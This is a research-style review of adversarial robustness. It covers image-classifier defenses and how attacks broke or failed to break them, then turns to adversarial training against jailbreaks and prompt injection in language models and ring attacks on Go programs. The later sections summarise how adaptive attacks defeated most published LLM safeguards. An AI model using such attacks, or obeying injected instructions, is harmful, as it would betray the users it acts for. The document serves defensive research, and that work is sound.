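The 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked at a budget of 8/255 show no simple benefit from claiming less:

| Claimed robust accuracy | Networks | Result under AutoAttack |
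|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 3 | All fell below 0.3% |
| 36% to 54% | 12 | None lost more than 6 points |
| 55% or more | 10 | Six lost more than 11 points, four lost less than 5 |

The middle range is roughly where adversarially trained networks of the time really were. Nine of those twelve networks train on adversarial examples, and the other three smooth the loss directly. The three lowest claims came from defenses that did neither. One of these, which trains a network's gradients to look like natural images, claimed only 15.5% and fell to 0.26%. (Croce and Hein had to retrain that network from its designers' code, so a small part of the drop may come from their copy.)

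Most of the very high claims did not hold up, but four did, which suggests that the method behind a number matters more than its size.

Mądry and colleagues were modest only about their numbers. The same paper concluded that secure neural networks "are within reach".

### Attacking one's own network and releasing it

Four of the nine papers that Athalye and colleagues examined came with complete source code: PGD training, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the input transformations, and random resizing and padding. Of these defenses, only PGD training withstood their attacks. Of the five without complete code, cascade adversarial training did too, and the other four were broken, one of them only partly. The comparison is weak because the sample is small, but it gives no sign that defenses with complete code were more robust.

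Releasing a defense's weights makes its survival more informative. Outsiders have attacked the MadryLab networks for years, using the exact weights behind the published figures, so the lack of a break is much stronger evidence of robustness than it would be for a defense that nobody else can run.

A defense's claimed accuracy depends partly on how hard its designers attack it. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty described below, then attacked the same trained network in three ways. Its accuracy was 56.44% under a 20-step attack, 54.95% under 200 steps with 20 restarts, and 52.81% when the 200-step attack was repeated toward each wrong class. They claimed the lowest figure. AutoAttack later measured 52.84%, and this was the only claim in Croce and Hein's main study that it failed to reduce. If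 Qin and colleagues had claimed the 20-step figure, AutoAttack would have reduced it by 3.6 points.

Their attack also reduced the accuracy of another group's published network, TRADES, to 52.58%. The original TRADES paper had claimed 56.43%, and AutoAttack later measured 53.08%. A thorough attack can therefore estimate robust accuracy fairly closely before publication, at least for networks of this kind.

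Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 defense with a 20-step attack and reported no results with restarts. Many defenses that were later broken had been tested harder, yet later attacks reduced this defense's claimed accuracy by only a few points. Rigorous testing by a defense's own creators therefore can't be the main reason PGD training survived.

A self-evaluation is also hard to judge fairly after the fact, because once someone breaks a defense, its designers' attack was by definition too weak. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had been tested with an adaptive attack, and a reader in 2019 might well have rated several of those evaluations as strong.

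### An ordinary network at test time

PGD training produces a normal classifier with unusual weights. An attacker can compute its exact gradient with the same few lines of code used for any other network. There is no preprocessing to approximate and no randomness to average over.

An adversarially trained model is already differentiable, which saves the attacker the most difficult step. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues divided an attack into four steps: running the defense, making it differentiable, taking one useful gradient step, and extending that to many steps. They describe the second step as often the hardest, though some defenses need no work there. Their best language model agent in early 2025 got 31 of 51 defenses to run, made 22 differentiable, produced a working one-step attack on 13, and extended 11 of those to a full attack. They also note that dozens of adversarial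 training variants differ in ways that matter for training but make no difference to an attacker.

The robustness of an ordinary network can still be badly overestimated. The standard example is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015. Distillation normally means training one network to imitate the output probabilities of another. In the defensive version, both networks divide their class scores by a large constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The defender trains the second network on the first one's softened probabilities, then sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys it. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

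The deployed network has the same architecture as an undefended one, but its scores are far too large. Suppose the temperature is 100 and training requires a gap of 5 between the two highest scores after they are divided by the temperature. The network must then produce a gap of 500 before division. At temperature 1, the wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, while the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$. Both that probability and the gradient round to zero, so the inflated scores mask the gradient in the familiar way.

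Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that attacks which avoid this problem succeed against defensive distillation every time, so the defense had not removed the adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues named defensive distillation among earlier work that, in their view, gave no good understanding of what it guaranteed.

Such failures are common. In Croce and Hein's study, 13 networks lost more than 10 points. Judging by their designs, nine of the 13 ran as a single differentiable network with nothing added at test time.

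Adversarially trained models have an ordinary form, which makes overestimates of their robustness quick to find. AutoAttack exposed all nine overestimates without modification. k-Winners-Take-All, by contrast, is a defense whose outputs jump whenever the ranking of its internal values changes. The k-Winners-Take-All paper claimed 52.4% robust accuracy.

| Attack | k-Winners-Take-All (%) | Qin and colleagues' network (%) |
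|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28 | 86.28 |
| FAB | 79.28 | 53.28 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 | 55.70 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | 32.34 | 52.85 |
| Square Attack (random search) | 20.44 | 60.01 |
| All four together | 18.50 | 52.84 |

On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB didn't fool the network on any image, and random search did better than every gradient attack. With more queries and restarts, random search reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so the earlier figure of 18.50% overstated the network's robustness. On the ordinary network, the accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within three points of each other, so an evaluator could have used any one of them and reached about the same conclusion.

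However, a defended network can still be robust if it includes unusual components. Attacks took more work when PixelDefend was placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but the classifier's robustness did not change.

### A smoother loss

Smoothness here means that the slope of the loss at an image is a good guide to the loss at other images within the perturbation budget. Two research groups measured smoothness, then tried to make models robust by training for it directly.

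Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from an attack called DeepFool. They then estimated the curvature in all 3,072 directions at 100 test images. Before this extra training, the loss curved strongly in a few directions and little in the rest. Afterward it was much flatter even in those few. Accuracy under attack, at a budget of 4/255, changed as follows:

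| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepFool | 11.0 | 57.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5 | 57.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 | 56.9 |

Testing with a one-step attack instead of 20-step PGD overestimates robust accuracy by 38 points for the original network and by four for the retrained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the more robust network is, paradoxically, in one sense easier to fool, because simple attacks work on it about as well as complex ones. Even a careless test of such a network therefore gives a roughly accurate estimate of its robustness.

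Curvature also affects how robust the network really is. Suppose the loss has to rise by $c$ before the answer changes. If the loss has slope $g$ along the gradient and curves upward at rate $\nu$, a change of length $r$ is just enough when $gr+\tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2=c$, so

$$r=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $g=1$ and $c=0.5$, an attacker needs a change of 0.5 if the loss is linear but only 0.25 if $\nu=8$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if $\nu$ is the largest curvature in any direction, no l2 change shorter than the formula gives can succeed, as long as a quadratic describes the loss well. The formula is exact if the gradient points in the most curved direction. After the extra training it nearly did, with an average alignment of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score about 0.02.

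To find out whether flattening causes robustness or only accompanies it, they fine-tuned ordinary networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. The penalty compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away in FGSM's direction:

$$\left\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x \ell(x)\right\|^2$$

The wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.0% to 41.4%. AutoAttack later reduced that to 38.50%, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained network. Smoothing therefore produced most of the robustness of PGD training without training on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training succeeds because it lowers curvature. Their result fits that explanation but leaves a gap of about 5.5 points unexplained. The penalty also uses FGSM's direction, so the two methods are more similar than they first appear.

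They also warn that a small gradient at the image isn't enough for robustness, since it may only stall the attack. Defensive distillation is an extreme case of this.

### Smoothness or a good search?

Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss strays from a straight line anywhere in the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|$$

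They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 five times and changed only the number of PGD steps in the training attack.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

All five networks have the same form when deployed and faced the same strong attack, so the quality of the search during training must account for the difference. Going from two steps to four raised robust accuracy from zero to 46%, and then quadrupling the steps added only a quarter of a percentage point. Apparently the search has to be good enough, but improving it further hardly helps. The number of steps needed varies, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step training held up at the same perturbation budget and collapsed only at larger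 ones.

But γ fell a hundredfold between the same two rows, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network became robust because training minimized the true worst-case loss or because the loss became smooth.

Another of their experiments comes closer. They kept the search weak but changed what it looked for. In place of the change that raises the loss most, the search looked for the change at which the straight-line prediction fails worst, and training then penalized that failure along with the ordinary loss on the clean image. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

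| Training method | One search step | Two search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on γ | 1.60 | 44.50 |

With the same two steps, the method with the smoothness penalty came close to full PGD training, while the other failed completely. This is the best evidence that smoothness itself contributes to robustness. The one-step column shows that the penalty has the same weakness as adversarial training, because training can't reduce curvature in the loss that the search fails to find.

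Even this comparison doesn't fully separate smoothness from low worst-case loss, because the mathematics ties them together. From the definition of γ, every allowed change satisfies

$$\ell(x+\delta)\le \ell(x)+\left|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues show that γ also limits the middle term. If the network gives the correct class a probability of $p$, then

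$$\left|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{p}},$$

apart from the error of a quadratic approximation. Suppose $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$. The clean loss is 0.105, the middle term is at most 0.471, and γ adds 0.1, so the loss can't exceed about 0.68 under any allowed change. That is just below $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so no allowed change can fool the network on this image. With γ at 10, the same calculation gives a limit of nearly 15, which guarantees nothing.

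A network that is confidently right and has a nearly linear loss must also have a low worst-case loss. Penalizing γ in effect pursues the same goal as PGD training, but is less likely to produce a network on which the search used in training fails.

In practice, penalizing the gradient term as well raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.30% to 47.00% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet network trained in 7 hours with two search steps, while ordinary adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours on the same hardware and reached 39.70%.

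The penalty also made the networks easier to evaluate. On one architecture, ordinary adversarial training had slightly higher accuracy than training with the penalty under the weaker of two strong attacks (53.96% against 52.99%), but lower accuracy under the stronger one (48.79% against 51.13%). Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may leave a little gradient masking, which would help explain why the measured accuracy of PGD-trained networks has tended to drop a few points over the years.

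The original MNIST network complicates this explanation. Its gradients are partly masked, but later attacks reduced its claimed l-infinity accuracy by barely more than a percentage point. A network can evidently be robust without informative gradients, which matter more for testing whether it is robust than for making it robust.

### Randomness backed by a proof

The nine randomized entries in Croce and Hein's study each lost between 5.9 and 37.7 percentage points of their claimed robust accuracy. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, fell from a claimed 52.8% with adversarial training to 26.3%. These losses alone do not show that randomness caused the defenses to fail.

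Randomized smoothing is a counterexample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, then no change with an l2 length below

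$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With $\sigma=0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale and $p=0.99$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58.

The proof works because moving the image a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. Whatever the classifier's boundaries, this shift can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $d/\sigma$. The answer stays the same as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is above zero, which means $p$ is above one half. The guarantee holds even if the underlying classifier has a jagged loss or no gradient, because averaging over the noise makes the combined answer change smoothly. It also holds if the attacker knows everything except the noise values, because it concerns the average over all of them.

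The method's limits follow from the same formula. The defender can't compute $p$ exactly and instead estimates a lower bound from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993. That caps the radius at $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma=0.25$. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.74, far outside that radius. More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Each certificate also takes thousands of runs of the network.

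The certified accuracies are also moderate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defenses, including this one, couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for larger perturbations.

A proof gives a lower bound on $R$, whereas every other method in this section only estimates $R$ from above. No attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below that bound unless the proof or the code contains a mistake.

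### Features and outcomes together

The table compares some of these defenses. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 unless the row gives another setting.

| Defense | What training aims at | Ordinary network when deployed | Smooth loss | Claimed | Re-measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Worst-case loss, good search | Yes | Yes | 47.04 | 44.04 | Eroded |
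| Penalty on γ and gradient size | A straight, shallow loss | Yes | Yes | 52.81 | 52.84 | Held |
| Curvature regularization | Low curvature | Yes | Yes | 41.4 | 38.50 | Eroded |
| Cascade adversarial training (0.015) | Worst-case loss, weak search | Yes | Not measured | 16 | 15 | Held |
| Adversarial logit pairing (ImageNet, 16/255) | Loss under targeted attacks | Yes | No | 27.9 | 0.6 | Broken |
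| Gradients that look like images | Appearance of gradients | Yes | Not measured | 15.5 | 0.26 | Broken |
| Defensive distillation | Softened labels | Yes | No | Attacks almost always fail | Attacks always succeed | Broken |
| PixelDefend | Ordinary loss | No | No | 46 | 9 | Broken |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Worst-case loss, weak search | No | No | 80 | 30 | Broken |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Worst-case loss, weak search | No | No | 52.4 | 18.50 | Broken |
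| ME-Net with adversarial training | Worst-case loss, weak search | No (random) | Not measured | 52.8 | 26.3 | Broken |
| Randomized smoothing (l2) | Accuracy under noise | No (random) | Yes, by proof | Proven radius | Same | Held |

The table has no column for how hard the designers attacked their own network, because any rating would depend partly on whether the defense survived. The smoothness column has some of the same problem, because researchers often look at the shape of a loss only after something has gone wrong, as happened with logit pairing. The table includes these defenses because they help separate the features from one another, so the share that failed is not a failure rate for defenses in general.

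Still, every defense in the table with a smooth loss kept most of its claimed accuracy, and every one whose loss is known to be rough was broken. The defenses that run as ordinary networks split four to three on survival. Training on adversarial examples didn't guarantee survival either, but the broken defenses that combined it with another method kept 18% to 30% accuracy, compared with 9% for PixelDefend.

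Croce and Hein tested two versions of a defense that replaces the softmax loss, apparently one with adversarial training and one without. Robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.48% for the first and from 31.4% to 0.00% for the second. All the robustness that survived seems to have come from adversarial training, though the two networks also differ in depth. However, the use of adversarial training does not by itself show that a defense is robust. An ensemble of diverse networks from the group that proposed the replacement loss was also tested in two versions, apparently with and without adversarial training, and they fell from 34.0% to 1.02% and from 30.4% to 0.00% at the smaller budget of 0.02.

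### What would separate the explanations

A good training search, a smooth loss and an ordinary network tend to occur together because each supports the others. An ordinary network gives the training attack exact gradients, so the attack finds changes close to the worst case. Training on those changes smooths the loss, which keeps the attack effective in the next round. If any part fails early, the others usually fail too, as in catastrophic overfitting. Most published defenses therefore have either all of these features or few of them, which makes it hard to tell from correlations across defenses which feature explains survival.

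An experiment could test whether robustness requires a smooth loss or only a low worst-case loss. Researchers could train one network with many PGD steps and an added term that rewards small ripples in the loss, steep enough to mislead gradient-based attacks but too shallow to change any answers. They would train a second network with the usual PGD method and the same architecture, data and computing budget. They would then test both with random search and other attacks that need no gradients, or make the networks small enough to verify exactly. If the rippled network were just as robust, smoothness would help with training and testing but would not be part of robustness itself. The MNIST network hints at that result, but MNIST is an unusually easy dataset where thresholding pixels works.

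To test whether modest claims, designers' attacks on their own defenses, and released code help explain survival, one outside team would need to obtain the weights of every defense accepted at a conference, public or not, and spend the same effort attacking each. Athalye and colleagues' study of ICLR 2018 defenses comes closest, but the only claims that held up came from adversarial training, so we can't tell from it whether a different kind of defense with equally careful designers would have done as well.

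## Does the same record hold for language models and game-playing systems?

So far, adversarial training has not held up as well for language models and Go-playing programs as it has for image classifiers. It usually stops the attacks used in training and often makes new attacks take more work, but researchers who searched for new attacks on the finished system have mostly found them. The most likely reason is that nobody has a search method outside images that is as strong as PGD and needs as little compute.

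Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model acting as another person's agent reads and follows them. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

### Why the worst prompt is hard to find

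PGD takes small steps, which text doesn't allow. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an attacker who adds 20 tokens to a prompt has about $10^{90}$ options, far fewer than the allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The larger obstacle is that the gradient, which is a good guide to where each pixel of an image should move, gives only a rough idea of what would happen if one whole token replaced another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods.

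Text also has no natural perturbation budget. A picture of a frog still looks like a frog if every pixel value changes by up to 8, but a prompt can change in every word and still ask for the same thing. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings and translations, which are ordinary sentences rather than tiny changes to attacks used in training.

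Scoring is also harder, because judging whether an answer is harmful is less clear-cut than checking an image's label. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually have another model grade them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked some of their automatic grader's decisions by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it had counted as successful may have failed.

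Adversarial training also takes far more computation for language models than for image classifiers. GCG, a standard attack on text, takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries for a single prompt. R2D2, a 2024 method that uses GCG during training, runs only about five steps at a time. Even so, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) per adversarial example and 26 minutes for one weight update. By comparison, PGD training on the CIFAR-10 image dataset needs seven gradient computations per example.

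### Changing the embeddings instead of the words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over words by attacking the model one stage later. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and those can change by small amounts. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), runs PGD on the embeddings and lets each one move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The training objective is

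$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $y$ a refusal, and $\delta^*$ is the allowed change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first expectation pushes the model away from the harmful answer and toward the refusal. The second covers ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ because, without it, a model could do well by refusing everything. The attack takes ten gradient steps, and a weight update takes about three seconds.

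Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues ran PGD on a model's activations at four layers, with a separate l2 limit at each, to find changes that bring out the harmful answer. They expected this to work better because inner layers represent more abstract features than the input does. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, they combined it with embedding attacks. Before this training, the most successful of six test attacks worked 48.8% of the time. Afterward, none worked more than 6.8% of the time.

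Both methods are approximations. Most altered embeddings correspond to no real text, so some training is wasted on inputs that nobody can type. Training can also miss paraphrases, because they may be far outside the small region around the original prompt.

Some evidence suggests the protection carries over to real text anyway. Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain when they ran the same fine-tuning without attacks. They report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, though their p-value (0.0075) implies only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result for real tokens, in which training on added text of one length can protect against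 quadratically longer additions.

*MixAT* (2025) tested several of these methods against seven kinds of attack, counting a request as safe only if all seven failed. AutoAttack uses the same rule for images. The figures are percentages for Zephyr-7B, another small open model, apparently on 40 harmful requests.

| Training | GCG succeeds | Paraphrases succeed | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
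|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 (GCG attacks) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Latent, better of two versions | 20.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| MixAT (paraphrases and embeddings) | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 97.5 |

Training on one kind of attack protects well against that kind but much less against others, as with l-infinity and l1 changes to images. R2D2's figures also overstate its robustness, because its model refuses most harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model had learned to respond more to the grammatical style of its training requests than to their content, which resembles label leaking in image classifiers.

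MixAT trains on embedding attacks applied to paraphrased requests, so it covers more of the space of possible attacks. Generating new attacks during training also helped, reducing the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded to 15%, from 25% when the training attacks were fixed in advance. However, MixAT's designers ran these tests themselves, using general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to their defense.

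Hu and colleagues divide the same problem into two errors, failing to find the worst change near a prompt and failing to train on the right prompts. CAT addresses only the first, so they have a second model write varied, natural prompts and then run CAT around each one. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also remove the limit on how far an embedding may move and restrict only the number of attack steps, which shows that the kind of size limit used for images means little here.

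Their theorem guarantees that if the generated prompts closely match the real ones, the average worst-case loss will match as well. But a type of prompt that accounts for one in a million prompts hardly affects the average, and an attacker who deliberately chooses it could still succeed every time.

### Twelve language model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published attacks on twelve recent defenses. Most of these defenses had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

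| Type of defense | Name | Attack success, re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
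| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest to adversarial training, since all three train the model itself on attack data. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of these three to that of image networks trained on fixed or one-step attacks. They argue that training gives meaningful robustness only when it includes a search for attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that search.

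The results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the twelve defenses didn't include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training, which search for attacks during training. Data Sentinel was among the twelve and failed even though its designers trained its detector with a min-max objective, so searching for attacks during training evidently isn't enough if the search is too weak.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the defenses and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. On images, by contrast, a few lines of code find adversarial examples far more reliably than any person. Adversarial training needs so many attacks that only automated ones are practical, so even training a language model against the best of them at every update would miss attacks that people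 can find.

The study chose its defenses to cover different techniques and tested them on different benchmarks, so its figures can't be used to rank them. It also gave the attackers large computing budgets, on the principle that a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker giving up early.

### Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak opponents

Some of these difficulties don't arise in Go. The rules define every legal move and determine who won, without the need for a judge. In principle, a program can also be robust without losing strength, since playing well includes playing well against strange opponents. If adversarial training worked anywhere outside images, one might expect it to work in Go.

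*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although amateurs can easily beat the adversary. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and misjudge the danger the ring is in. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defenses against this attack, then trained new adversaries that could query the defended program but couldn't see its weights or compute gradients through it.

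KataGo's developer had already begun the first defense in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-made positions based on the attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The second defense had nine rounds. In each, the program trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the updated program. For the third, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process the board.

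The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level at about 64 visits or more.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, Dec 2023 | New strategy without a ring | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-made positions, Dec 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
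| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

Training on hand-made positions stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But training that adversary further, with 8% of the compute spent on the defense, brought its win rate back up to as much as 92%. The hand-made positions had not prepared KataGo for the new strategy in the first row, which gets it to give away two stones for no reason.

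In each of the nine rounds, the new version of the program learned to beat the previous adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the older ones too. The final version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Yet the separately trained adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the program's compute.

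Almost all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each one separately.

The vision transformer took 563 days of GPU time to train and won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it still lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The architecture therefore isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself.

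The defenses did increase the compute needed to attack each program. The separately trained adversary also won only 4% of games when the nine-round program searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against undefended KataGo with that much search. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since each fixed attack takes little compute to stop.

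The obstacle was producing enough attacks. Finding new adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. PGD training also uses most of its compute on attacks, but it generates a new one for every image at every weight update. The Go experiment had only nine adversaries in all, so it was closer to training on a slowly growing collection of attacks.

### More prompt injections, weaker agents

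A larger collection of attacks may not help if it repeats the same few many times. He, Wang and colleagues tested this in *PIPETTE* (November 2026) with two automated tools for finding prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained agents on each collection and tested the agents against three unfamiliar attacks.

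The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the most effective of the three. The last column is for attacks collected by their own new tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behavior | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
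| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of safe behavior | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

In three of four cases, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller, but the evidence is thin. The largest difference, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 out of 40, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The other three differences are one or two tasks each, and one of them favors the larger collection. The 40 tasks were also known weak spots, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them.

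He and colleagues think that a tool that finds one effective trick keeps rewording it, so the agent learns to resist that trick and little else. Their measure of how well each collection covers unfamiliar attacks stopped rising early for both tools, though the measure depends on a language model's ratings, which they haven't checked against human judgments. But PIPETTE collected the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B) and produced the most robust agents in all four cases, so having more attacks isn't harmful in itself.

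PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new kinds of attack, then trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. He et al. tested the resulting agents with two programs that revised their attacks over about 250 attempts per task. The figures are the stronger program's success rates, in percent.

| Model | No added defense | Earlier defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
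| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 12.5 (MetaSecAlign) | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 30.0 (SecOPD) | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5 | None tested | 10.0 |

The agents remained useful after training. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after hardening, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before.

These are the best results for any language model defense discussed here, but they should be read with the most caution. PIPETTE's designers ran the tests, the attacking model was small, and the attack programs had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. Such conditions can matter a lot. In the same kind of test, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues measured 96%. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different models, but an attack that succeeds only 17.5% of the time on an undefended model can't tell us much about a defended one.

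PIPETTE also collects all its attacks against the original model and then trains once. It never searches for new weaknesses in the hardened agent, so in that respect it still trains on a fixed set of attacks.

### Which language model defenses have held up best?

No language model defense in these studies has withstood a strong, independent attack designed for it, though several have partly held up under weaker independent tests.

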